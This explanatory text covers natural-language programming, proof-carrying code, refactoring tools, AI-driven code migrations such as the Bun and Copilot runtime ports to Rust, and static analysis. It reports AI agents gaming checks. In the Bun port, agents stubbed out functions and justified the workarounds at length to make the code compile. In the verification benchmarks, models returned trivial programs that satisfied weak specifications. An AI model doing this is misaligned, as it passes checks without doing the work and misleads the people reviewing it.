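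Supporters of English as the next high-level language can point to the history of compilers. Programmers in the 1950s doubted that a compiler could replace their skill with registers, but most of them eventually stopped looking at machine code. The general argument, that life becomes easier for people if the machine carries more of the burden, is older than language models. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra summarised and then attacked it in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979).

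There is also good evidence that English is often enough. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from VeriContest, a benchmark of programming contest problems published in May 2026. Given only the English description, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that passed the tests on its first attempt for 92% of the problems. However, contest descriptions are unusually careful, because their writers know that thousands of strangers will rely on them. These descriptions typically state the permitted inputs and include examples, while the shop owner's request for ten percent off does neither.

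Dijkstra's main objection to programming in natural language was that changing the interface between people and machines can change the total amount of work, not just how it is divided, because communicating across the interface is also work. He argued that formal symbols reduce this work by ruling out nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in everyday language. In his account, mathematics stagnated while it remained verbal, and symbols later let schoolchildren do what had once required genius. Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmable in people's native languages would be as hard to build as to use. Such machines now exist, but his argument that they would be hard to use still has force.

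An audit of another benchmark, CLEVER, gives some idea of how ambiguous English descriptions can be. Each of its 161 small programming tasks includes turning an English description into a formal specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found 13 tasks whose descriptions had a defensible reading other than the official one. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write out every admissible reading, up to four per task, for the 105 tasks on which it had failed to match the official specification in a run with extra guidelines. Many of those official specifications were faulty, but even among the 24 tasks with a sound one, the model could prove that a reading matched it for only 9. The functions are only a few lines long, and the model had sample inputs and outputs.

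The most important difference from a compiler is that programmers cannot safely discard the generated code and recreate it later from the specification. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, so programmers can keep the source and regenerate the machine code whenever they like. If the shop kept only the owner's sentence and regenerated the program every month, the rounding rule might change, and there would be no definition to show which version was wrong. The shop therefore has to keep the generated code, review it and treat it as the real source. English lets people program at a higher level, in that they write less and leave more to the machine, but it does not yet replace the underlying programming language the way Fortran replaced assembly for many users.

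### Code that comes with a proof

A model can also write a proof that its code meets a formal specification. A separate proof checker, which contains no language model, then accepts or rejects the proof, so it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding" and contrasts it with "vibe coding", which generates code from an informal description without such a guarantee.

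Much of this work uses Dafny, Verus, or Lean. In Dafny, the programmer writes conditions next to the code, and a solver tries to prove that the code meets them. For loops, the solver often needs a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. If a loop adds up the prices in an order, the invariant might be that after k items the total equals the sum of the first k prices. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. In Lean, the author builds the proof with a series of commands, and a small core program checks the result.

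Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between the three languages. They removed any existing code and proofs. In the experiments, a model received a specification, wrote code and a proof, and could revise both after reading the checker's error messages, usually for five attempts in total. A script rejected known tricks such as `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept a contradiction, from which it can prove anything.

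Bursuc and colleagues reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language did less well, as the table shows. They suggest reasons for the differences between languages. Verus proofs have to deal with machine integers that can overflow, like the ones in the shop's tax calculation. In Lean, the models had probably seen more mathematics than program verification, and they got feedback on their proofs only five times, while people who write Lean get it constantly.

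| Benchmark | Model receives | Model writes | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, June 2024 | specification and code | proof hints | 68% |
| DafnyBench, September 2025 | specification and code | proof hints | 89% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny | specification | code and proof | 68% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Verus | specification | code and proof | 31% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | specification | code and proof | 18% |
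| VeriContest in Verus, May 2026 | specification and code | proof | 14% |
| VeriContest in Verus, May 2026 | English description | all three | 5% |
| VeriContest in Lean, October 2026 | specification and code | proof | 100% |

Scores on VeriContest rose from 14% to 100% in five months. Serbanuta and colleagues, who developed the verifier used for the later result, translated the specifications and Rust programs into Lean and had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

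The two results come from very different conditions. GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem, while the later agents could submit up to 40 versions and run Lean freely between submissions. To separate the effect of the newer model from that of repeated feedback, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts per problem, for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Both the newer model and the feedback therefore seem to have helped, although the published Verus proofs may have been in the model's training data. This is less of a concern for the Lean result because nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

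Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus the most time, using its lowest effort setting. For short programs with a formal specification, writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle.

Generating larger programs from specifications is still less well tested. Most tasks in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their result carries over to customers' software, for which someone has to write the specification from scratch. Two other projects work with code that is closer to such software. *P³* (2026) introduces a benchmark drawn from real GitHub libraries, in which a model receives the specification and writes the code and proof. *AutoSpec* (2026) translates existing Rust programs into Lean with a fixed procedure, because a language model might change a program's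 meaning.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows that the code meets the specification, and nothing more. Suppose the web shop needs to sort a list of prices, and someone specifies in Dafny that no number in the result may be larger than the one after it:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |b| - 1 ==> b[i] <= b[i + 1]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and the code below it returns an empty list for any input. Dafny correctly accepts this program because an empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order. The specification omits the requirement that the result contain the same numbers as the input.

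Suppose a program must sort the prices 30, 10 and 30. If the specification requires only that the result be in ascending order and have the same length as the input, the program can return 0, 0, 0. Also requiring every input price to appear in the result, and every number in the result to come from the input, rules that out but still permits 10, 10, 30. To permit only 10, 30, 30, the specification must require each price to appear as many times in the result as in the input, which is written in Dafny as `multiset(a) == multiset(b)`.

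Real benchmarks contain errors of this kind. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solved tasks by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In Dafny, models sometimes responded to a weak specification with a trivial program, which the verifier correctly accepted. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong official specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. Many scores on CLEVER therefore understated what models could do. In the original evaluation, models completed only one task from start to finish, while the agents in the audit completed up to 59 by the same standard. On tasks without such faults, the agents' success rate reached 96%.

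The problem remains when a model also writes the specification. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from the English description for only 48% of the problems, about half its success rate for writing the program itself. A team that relied on such a specification would be checking the code against something less reliable than the code. Agents with better tools have since done better, and those in the audit produced specifications they judged valid for up to 98.8% of CLEVER's tasks. That figure depends largely on the agents' own judgement, because no proof checker can compare a formula with an English sentence.

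*claimcheck* (2026) describes a tool that attempts this comparison with language models. One model call translates the formal specification back into English without access to the requirement, and a second compares the two English texts. This method found more mismatches than asking a model to compare the requirement with the formula directly, raising the detection score by 8 to 10 percentage points. Including the requirement in the first call lowered the score by up to 3 points, perhaps because the model tended to read the intended meaning into the formula. The tool should translate the faulty sorting specification as requiring only that the result be in order, and a shop owner who cannot read Dafny could then notice that the prices were missing.

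## Refactoring tools and automated code migration

A generated program can go wrong because its specification is missing or faulty. Refactoring mostly avoids this problem because the old program already defines what the new one must do. The same is true of much code migration, which moves existing code to a new language, library or data format. The difficulty is making sure that nothing changes except what was intended.

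### Renaming one variable

Suppose the web shop takes €5 off every order, and one method also subtracts a €2 voucher:

```
class Order {
    int discount = 500;

    int amountDue(int goods) {
        int voucher = 200;
        return goods - voucher - discount;
    }
}
```

For a €60 order, the method returns 5,300 cents. A programmer decides that `discount` would be a better name for the voucher and replaces the word with a text editor. The two lines inside the method become:

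```
int discount = 200;
return goods - discount - discount;
```

In Java, a variable declared inside a method hides one of the same name declared outside it, so both uses of `discount` now refer to the voucher, a problem programmers call variable capture. The code compiles without errors, but the shop charges €56 instead of €53.

A refactoring tool starts by parsing the code into a tree, as a compiler does. Unlike a compiler, it has to keep the comments and layout, because people will go on reading the code. It then resolves names, working out which declaration each one refers to. For example, it records that `voucher` in the last line refers to the variable inside the method and `discount` to the one outside. A text search-and-replace cannot work this out, and it would also change the word "voucher" in an email to customers.

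The tool then checks preconditions, which must hold for the change to be safe. The new name must be legal in Java, the method must not already contain a variable with that name, and no code in the renamed variable's scope may use an outer variable called `discount`. The last line violates the third condition, so the tool refuses the rename or warns the programmer. If the method didn't use the €5 discount, the rename would be safe.

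Some tools can repair the conflict instead. In *Sound and Extensible Renaming for Java* (2008), Max Schäfer, Torbjörn Ekman and Oege de Moor proposed a single rule, that every name must refer to the same declaration after the change as before. Where a short name would break the rule, the tool writes a longer one. In Java, `this.discount` always means the outer variable, so the last line becomes `return goods - discount - this.discount;` and the result is 5,300 again.

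The tool rewrites the text only after these checks, at the positions it recorded while parsing. The programmer then compiles the program and runs its tests to verify the result, because the tool cannot find every use of a name. For example, a Java program can read the text "amountDue" from a settings file and call the method with that name. If a programmer renames the method, the settings file will still contain the old name, and the program will fail when it tries the call.

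### From Opdyke's thesis to the Refactoring Browser

In his 1992 University of Illinois thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, William Opdyke defined preserving behaviour as giving the same outputs for the same inputs before and after a change. No tool can check this directly for every program, so Opdyke listed seven properties for a refactoring to maintain, such as distinct class names and type-safe assignments, and gave each refactoring preconditions meant to guarantee them.

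Don Roberts, John Brant and Ralph Johnson, also at Illinois, turned the idea into a practical tool, which they described in *A Refactoring Tool for Smalltalk* (1997). Smalltalk programs do not declare the types of their variables, so the source code often doesn't show which method a call will run. For example, an order and an invoice may both have a method called `total`, and a call to `total` could run either one.

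To rename a method, the Refactoring Browser found the calls to it by running the program. It replaced the old method with a wrapper, which traced each call back to the line it came from and rewrote that line. This identified calls precisely, but only those the program made during the run. If nobody opened the refund form, for example, a call in that form kept the old name.

Roberts and his colleagues recalled that they rarely used the first version because it was a separate program. They started using the tool regularly once it was part of the editor they already worked in.

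### Why programmers kept refactoring by hand

By the 2000s, editors such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA offered dozens of refactorings from a menu, but programmers used them far less than they could have. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Emerson Murphy-Hill, Chris Parnin and Andrew Black, 2009) compared changes in source code with logs of tool use and found that programmers did about 90% of refactorings by hand. These programmers maintained Eclipse's own refactoring tools, so they probably knew what the menu offered, but the sample of changes was small.

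A later survey found a smaller gap. For *Why We Refactor?* (2016), Danilo Silva, Nikolaos Tsantalis and Marco Tulio Valente wrote to GitHub developers who had just refactored code. Of these, 55% had done it by hand and 38% with a tool. The most common reason for working by hand was that developers did not trust the tools with complex refactorings. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 40% of developers refactored code every day.

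The distrust had some basis. In *Automated Testing of Refactoring Engines* (2007), Brett Daniel and colleagues generated many small Java programs and refactored them in Eclipse and NetBeans, exposing 21 new bugs in Eclipse and 24 in NetBeans. Milos Gligoric and colleagues later ran Eclipse's refactorings on five large open-source Java projects and found 77 bugs, according to Gheyi and colleagues.

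One bug in IntelliJ IDEA shows how small the cause can be. It involves Extract Method, a refactoring that moves a piece of code into a method of its own. The original program printed the first item of a list only if a condition `c` was true. IntelliJ moved the whole test into a new method `g` and passed it the item:

```
if (c) print(x[0]); else print("ok");    // before
g(c, x[0]);                              // after
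```

Java evaluates a method's arguments before the method runs. The new program therefore reads the first item even if `c` is false, and crashes if the list is empty. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report. A precondition could have stopped this change, but someone has to think of the right preconditions for every refactoring and every language feature that might interact with it. A tool with broad preconditions will refuse many harmless changes, which gives programmers another reason to refactor by hand.

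### Changing a whole company's code

At large companies, one change can affect more code than an editor can load. Google keeps most of its source code in a single repository, which held about two billion lines in 2015. If an engineer replaces a widely used C++ function, thousands of calls may need to change.

*Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* (2013), by Hyrum Wright and colleagues, describes a tool that combines the C++ compiler Clang with MapReduce, Google's system for spreading a job over many computers. The engineer writes a pattern, such as "a call to this function with an empty second argument", and code that produces the replacement. Each computer parses its share of the files with Clang, so names resolve as they do when the program is built, and outputs a list of edits. Because many files include the same shared code, the same edit can appear thousands of times, so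 ClangMR removes duplicates before applying the edits.

If all the edits were submitted as one change, no single person could review it, other engineers would alter some of the files in the meantime, and one failed test could hold up everything. Google therefore uses a tool called Rosie, which Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg describe in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016). Rosie splits the change into pieces according to which team owns the code. It tests each piece separately, sends it to the owners for review and submits it once they approve. Both the old and new functions have to stay in the codebase until the last piece is submitted, when the engineer can delete the old one.

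Making edits this easy puts pressure on reviewers. In 2013, Google began requiring approval before a large-scale change could start, and Potvin and Levenberg report that the number of submissions through Rosie fell the following year.

Some migrations don't fit a pattern. Google's advertising business had stored many of its identifiers as 32-bit whole numbers, which have the same upper limit as the shop's order totals, and needed to move them to 64 bits. In the source code, an identifier looks like any other whole number. It may pass through several functions under different names, and a test may contain it as a plain number such as 1234, so no rule can pick out the numbers to change without information about what they stand for.

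*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, by Celal Ziftci and colleagues (2025), describes a system that uses a language model to migrate code. It starts from a known identifier and follows references through Google's code index to collect the places that might need editing. The model then writes the edits, automatic checks compile the code and run the tests, and a developer reviews the result before the code's owners do.

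Over twelve months, three developers used the system for 39 migrations and submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits. The model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the migrations took half as long as earlier ones done by hand. The estimate is much less reliable than the counts, because they made it from memory and nobody did the same migration both with the system and by hand. If it is roughly right, generating about 70% of the edits saved only 50% of the time, presumably because people still had to check the edits and get them through review.

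Another Google paper from the same year, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* by Stoyan Nikolov and colleagues, describes a simpler case. Google moved 5,359 test files from an old version of the JUnit testing library to a newer one in three months, changing more than 149,000 lines. About 87% of the code that the model generated was committed without human correction. Test files are well suited to this kind of migration because anyone can run them before and after to see whether they still pass.

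The music service Spotify has thousands of repositories instead of one, and runs an agent called Honk in the background to migrate them. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes how the company dealt with the resulting backlog of automated pull requests and pushed its teams to standardise their code. As with Google's Rosie, the bottleneck is approval, because an agent can open a pull request in every repository overnight but someone still has to approve each one.

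### Refactoring by language models

A traditional tool carries out the refactoring that the programmer picks from its menu. A language model can respond to a request like "make this class easier to read", which requires deciding what to change. But it doesn't check preconditions before changing the code. It writes a new version, any part of which may differ from the old one.

Bo Liu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024) that 13 of 176 refactorings by ChatGPT changed what the program did or contained a syntax error. They proposed using a program to compare the model's version with the original and identify the standard refactorings it amounts to, then having a conventional tool apply those to the original code. This keeps the model's choice of what to improve without its mistakes in writing the code, but it can't work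 for improvements that no conventional tool offers.

A model's results also depend heavily on the system around it. *MANTRA*, by Yisen Xu and colleagues (2025), had a model attempt the same kinds of change that developers had made in 703 refactorings across ten Java projects. With a plain prompt, the model produced code that compiled and passed all tests in 8.7% of cases. The share rose to 82.8% when the system added examples of similar past refactorings, a second agent to review the code, and a third to repair it after failed tests.

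Refactorings that span many files were harder. *RefactorBench* (2025), by Dhruv Gautam and colleagues, contains 100 such tasks for Python projects. The agents of the time completed 22% of them from the basic instructions, while a developer under time pressure completed 87%. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 22% is mainly of historical interest.

A refactored program can pass its tests and still contain an error. If a test of the web shop sets the general discount to €2, the same as the voucher, the captured variable makes no difference and the faulty rename passes. Often no test runs the refactored code. Napol Rachatasumrit and Miryung Kim (2012) studied the history of three Java projects and found that existing tests covered only 22% of the refactored methods and fields.

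Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, examined the code itself instead of using tests. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 refactor 450 Java files from 15 open-source projects, and used a program called PMD to count "code smells", signs of awkward structure such as an overlong method, before and after. The counts fell by 68% to 73%, depending on the model. On a subset of 150 files, the same models typically removed fewer smells and made larger edits when asked directly, without REFINE's planning and checks.

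But a program can have fewer smells because it does less. REFINE's automatic checks included a requirement that a new version keep at least 85% of the original methods, but some versions still lacked public methods, which other files may call. Others had altered assertions, the lines that stop a program when something is wrong. The models were given only one file at a time, so they had no information about which methods other files called. Waseem and colleagues treat the output as candidates that still need compiling, testing and human review.

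### Models as judges

When tests miss behavioural changes and formal preconditions are incomplete, developers can also use a model to check whether a refactoring was correct. Gheyi and colleagues gave models 226 pairs of Java programs from bug reports about Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, each showing the code before and after a faulty refactoring. GPT-5.4 detected 93.8% of the faults. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that can run on a good home computer, detected 80.5%.

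These figures are weak evidence of how useful such a judge would be in practice. All 226 refactorings were faulty, so a program that labelled every refactoring faulty would have scored 100%. In 185 of them, the new code did not compile, which a compiler detects automatically and without mistakes. Only 41 silently changed the program's behaviour. The programs were also very short, averaging 11 lines, and the bug reports had been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data.

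A companion study, *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026), tested GPT-OSS-20B on 217 refactorings, some correct and some faulty, that Rope, a refactoring tool for Python, had made to a language-processing library. The model received only the changed lines and had to predict whether the program would still behave the same. The study uncovered 13 distinct bugs in Rope, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of the reports. The model missed few of the behavioural changes, but it also raised false alarms about correct refactorings.

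One of the 13 bugs concerns `WordList`, a variant of Python's built-in list. Its `extend` method converted each item it added to a special word type. Inlining a method means replacing each call to it with the method's body and then deleting the method. When Rope inlined `extend`, it deleted the method but left a call in place. That call then ran the built-in list's `extend` method, which adds items without converting them. The program ran without an error or a warning, but the list contained the wrong type of data.

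A single Python developer with ten years' experience decided the right answers for this study and, like the model, saw only the changed lines. If a change broke code elsewhere in the project, both would have missed it, and the study would have counted the model's answer as correct. A model judge like this is best at picking out changes that deserve a closer look.

### Bun, from Zig to Rust

In 2026, engineers began using agents to move entire programs into another language. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, as in C. Bun also handles JavaScript data that a garbage collector manages, and mixing the two approaches had kept causing memory leaks and crashes. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler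 rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it to Rust by hand, working on nothing else. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days, from 3 to 14 May. At standard prices, the model usage would have cost around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest, but he also describes what went wrong in considerable detail.

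He started with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of data to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448, keeping the structure of the Zig code so that the team would still recognise it. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and two others looked only for faults, without seeing the writer's reasoning.

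At first, agents sharing a copy of the code overwrote each other's work within two minutes, until Sumner restricted the commands they could use. Later the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Agents told to get the code to compile replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. Sumner instructed the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. His general policy was to change the process that produced the code and leave the code itself to the agents.

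The main check was Bun's test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions. The suite runs about 1.39 million individual checks on one Linux system. In the first full run on the company's test machines, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. He read a lot of the new code next to the old, but relied mainly on the tests and the reviewing agents because the change was over a million lines.

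The tests still missed 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did, all of which the team has fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig evaluates an assertion's condition in every version of a program, while Rust leaves `debug_assert!`, and any code inside it, out of the version that users receive. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to a list, so in the released version the file was missing from the list, and pages under development sometimes failed to reload. Developers running the debug version would not have seen the problem.

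Another fault came from unfinished work. An agent had written 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, with a comment saying the number was a placeholder. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

The Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. After a test program bundled the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. The Rust version is also 2–5% faster on the published benchmarks. About 4% of its code remains in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler cannot fully check that memory is used safely, mostly because Bun relies on libraries written in C and C++.

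Anthropic has shipped the port inside Claude Code since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public, which supports the claim that Claude Code includes the port.

### The Copilot runtime

GitHub, by contrast, ported its Copilot runtime in pieces. The runtime is the software that runs GitHub's coding agent. It manages sessions, lets the agent use tools and sends requests to language models. GitHub wanted to build the runtime directly into other programs, but this was awkward because it was written in TypeScript and needed a separate JavaScript system to run.

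Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner Microsoft, led the port to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), citing his account, reports that the port produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. It took roughly $120,000 in model usage and three weeks of Toub's time. Each pull request replaced one component. The Rust and TypeScript parts could call each other, so the team kept adding features and shipped 135 releases during the port.

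| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| New code | about 780,000 lines of Rust | over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Duration | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Model usage | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Estimate for people alone | three engineers for a year | a team for one to two years |
| Method | everything at once | 128 pull requests |

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated tests and human review as the checks on the port. However, no human read all 800,000 lines, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović notes that teammates of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new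 runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and up to 21 times as fast when built into another. Copilot's terminal interface is still in TypeScript, according to GitHub's release notes (2026).

The estimates for people working without agents come from the engineers who led the two ports, and nobody can check them. The ports would probably not have happened otherwise. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time, and Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. The ports therefore added over 1.5 million lines of machine-written code but replaced little work that people would otherwise have done.

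### What the old program does not reveal

Engineer's Codex warns that agents rewriting a program tend to miss its hidden behaviour. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls an older migration, in which he ported the blogging program DasBlog by hand to a newer version of Microsoft's web technology. Old links still had to work, and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords, both requirements that an agent might miss. Tests of how the program displays a blog post would not catch a login failure that locked out everyone with an account.

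Running both versions and comparing their results can uncover some of this. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes an add-on for Claude Code that does this with identical inputs, allowing for small rounding differences. It also plants errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them. If they don't, a clean test run means little. The add-on labels well-supported results "PROVEN", which overstates what a comparison on a limited set of inputs can show. Such a comparison is very different from the proofs that Lean checks.

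Some teams accept a looser standard than identical behavior. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to translate Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They guided the work using the translated agent's scores on public benchmarks, which measure how many programming tasks an agent completes. A good score shows that the translation is useful, but not that it behaves like the original, because two agents could reach the same score while solving different tasks or handling a user's files quite differently.

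## Automatic error detection: type checkers, static analysers and AI bug finders

A refactoring tool that works correctly preserves a program's bugs, so finding them is a separate task. Static analysis tools find some of them by examining code without running it. Compilers do some static analysis, and separate analysers do more. Since about 2025, AI agents have also found errors in well-tested programs that years of other checks had missed.

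### Type checking

JavaScript doesn't check types before a program runs. Suppose the web shop adds €5 shipping to a €60 order and reads the shipping cost from a form on the page. Forms deliver text, so the program adds the number 6000 and the text "500", both in cents. JavaScript joins the two into "6000500", and the customer owes €60,005.

TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of JavaScript with types, catches the mistake in advance:

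```
function addShipping(goods: number, shipping: number): number {
    return goods + shipping;
}

addShipping(6000, form.shipping);
```

The checker works through the program's tree from the smallest parts upwards. The first line declares `goods` and `shipping` as numbers, so their sum is a number, which matches the declared result. In the call, 6000 is a number but `form.shipping` is text, so the checker reports an error there. It doesn't need the actual amounts, so one check covers every order. But like Java's compiler, it would miss the mistake in the discount code, where `>` should have been `>=`.

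*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) measured how many real bugs type checkers would catch. The researchers took 400 bugs that JavaScript projects had already fixed, went back to the code just before each fix, added types by hand and ran TypeScript and Facebook's checker Flow. Each checker caught 15% of the bugs. The sample left out type errors that programmers correct before sharing their code, so the share in everyday work is probably higher. However, the researchers knew that the code they were annotating contained a bug, which may have helped them add types that exposed it.

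Projects that use types don't necessarily have fewer bugs. Bogner and Merkel's *To Type or Not to Type* (2022) found that bug fixes made up 20.6% of changes in TypeScript projects and 12.6% in JavaScript ones. Teams may choose TypeScript for more complicated projects, so the comparison doesn't show that types are useless. Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner's *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026) found that TypeScript had reduced type errors, but that failures now often come from the tools that assemble a program from its parts.

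### Linting

A linter looks for patterns in code that usually indicate a mistake. The name comes from Lint, a program that Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s to examine C code. In JavaScript, one equals sign stores a value and three compare two values, so this line gives everybody the discount:

```
if (voucher = "SUMMER") applyDiscount();
```

The linter parses the code into a tree and checks each part against a list of rules. One rule describes an `if` whose condition assigns a value. This line matches the rule, so the linter prints a warning with the line number.

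Some programmers store a value inside a condition on purpose, for example to fetch the next order and test whether there was one. The warning is then a false positive, meaning there is no error. ESLint, a popular JavaScript linter, lets programmers mark such cases with an extra pair of parentheses. Rules like this are quick to write and run, but each one covers only a mistake that somebody thought to describe.

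### Abstract interpretation

Many errors depend on the values that variables take while the program runs. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general theory for finding such errors. An analyser based on it works through the program using a rough description of all possible values instead of the actual ones. A simple description is an interval, such as "from 0 to 10".

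Suppose the shop copies ten prices from one array, or numbered list, to another. The positions in each array run from 0 to 9:

```
int i = 0;
int j = 0;
while (i <= 10) {
    copy[j] = prices[i];
    i = i + 1;
    j = j + 1;
}
```

The analyser records which values `i` and `j` can have each time the program reaches the `while` line. After each round, it merges the new values with the earlier ones:

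| Step | `i` | `j` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After two rounds | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Both upper limits keep rising, so the analyser drops them | 0 or more | 0 or more |
| After one more round | 0 to 11 | 0 or more |

Dropping the limits is called widening. Without it, the range of `i` would stop growing after eleven rounds, but the range of `j` would keep growing by one each round, so the analysis would never finish. In the last step, the condition `i <= 10` restores a limit by keeping `i` between 0 and 10 inside the loop, so `i` is at most 11 when the program returns to the `while` line. Another round would change nothing, so the analysis is complete.

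Inside the loop, `i` can therefore be 10, but the last position in the array is 9. The analyser correctly warns about `prices[i]`. The loop runs eleven times, and the programmer should have written `i < 10`.

After the correction, `i` stays between 0 and 9 inside the loop and that warning disappears. The analyser still warns about `copy[j]`, because the condition doesn't mention `j` and so gives it no upper limit. This warning is a false positive, because `j` always equals `i`, but the analyser keeps a separate interval for each variable and cannot record that they are equal.

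An analyser can avoid this false positive by also tracking the difference between the two variables, which takes more computation. Astrée, built by the Cousots and colleagues, combines many such descriptions and adapts them to one kind of program. In 2003 it proved, with no false alarms, that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight control software contained none of the run-time errors it checks for.

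### Why every analyser makes mistakes

No analyser, however refined, can always decide correctly whether a program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in the early 1950s.

A short argument shows why this is true for array errors. Suppose a tool always finishes and reports whether a program will read past the end of an array. A programmer can then write a program that runs the tool on its own source code and does the opposite of what the tool predicts:

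```
if (the tool finds no error in this program)
    read past the end of an array
else
    stop
```

A program can be written to run an error-detection tool on its own code and then do the opposite of what the tool reports. If the tool finds no error, the program makes one, so the tool has missed it. If the tool reports an error, the program stops without making one, so the report is a false alarm. The tool can avoid both mistakes only by never giving an answer about that program.

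Hardly anyone writes programs like this, but tool designers also have to choose between false alarms and missed errors when checking ordinary code, as the warning about `copy[j]` shows. Java's compiler gives some false alarms. It rejects code when it can't establish that a variable has a value before it is used, even if the program's conditions guarantee that it does. Makers of commercial bug finders more often accept missed errors to keep false alarms down.

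### When most warnings are false

The share of false warnings depends on the code as well as the tool. Suppose an analyser examines 10,000 places where something could go wrong. It catches 90% of the real errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct places:

| Real errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
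| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

If 100 of 10,000 places in the code contain errors, 85% of the warnings are false, because there are 99 correct places for every faulty one. For half of the warnings to be real, the tool could wrongly flag only 90 of the 9,900 correct places, or less than 1%. The same tool will give a higher share of false alarms on code with fewer errors, so it will seem worse to the people who read its warnings.

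### What made developers act on warnings

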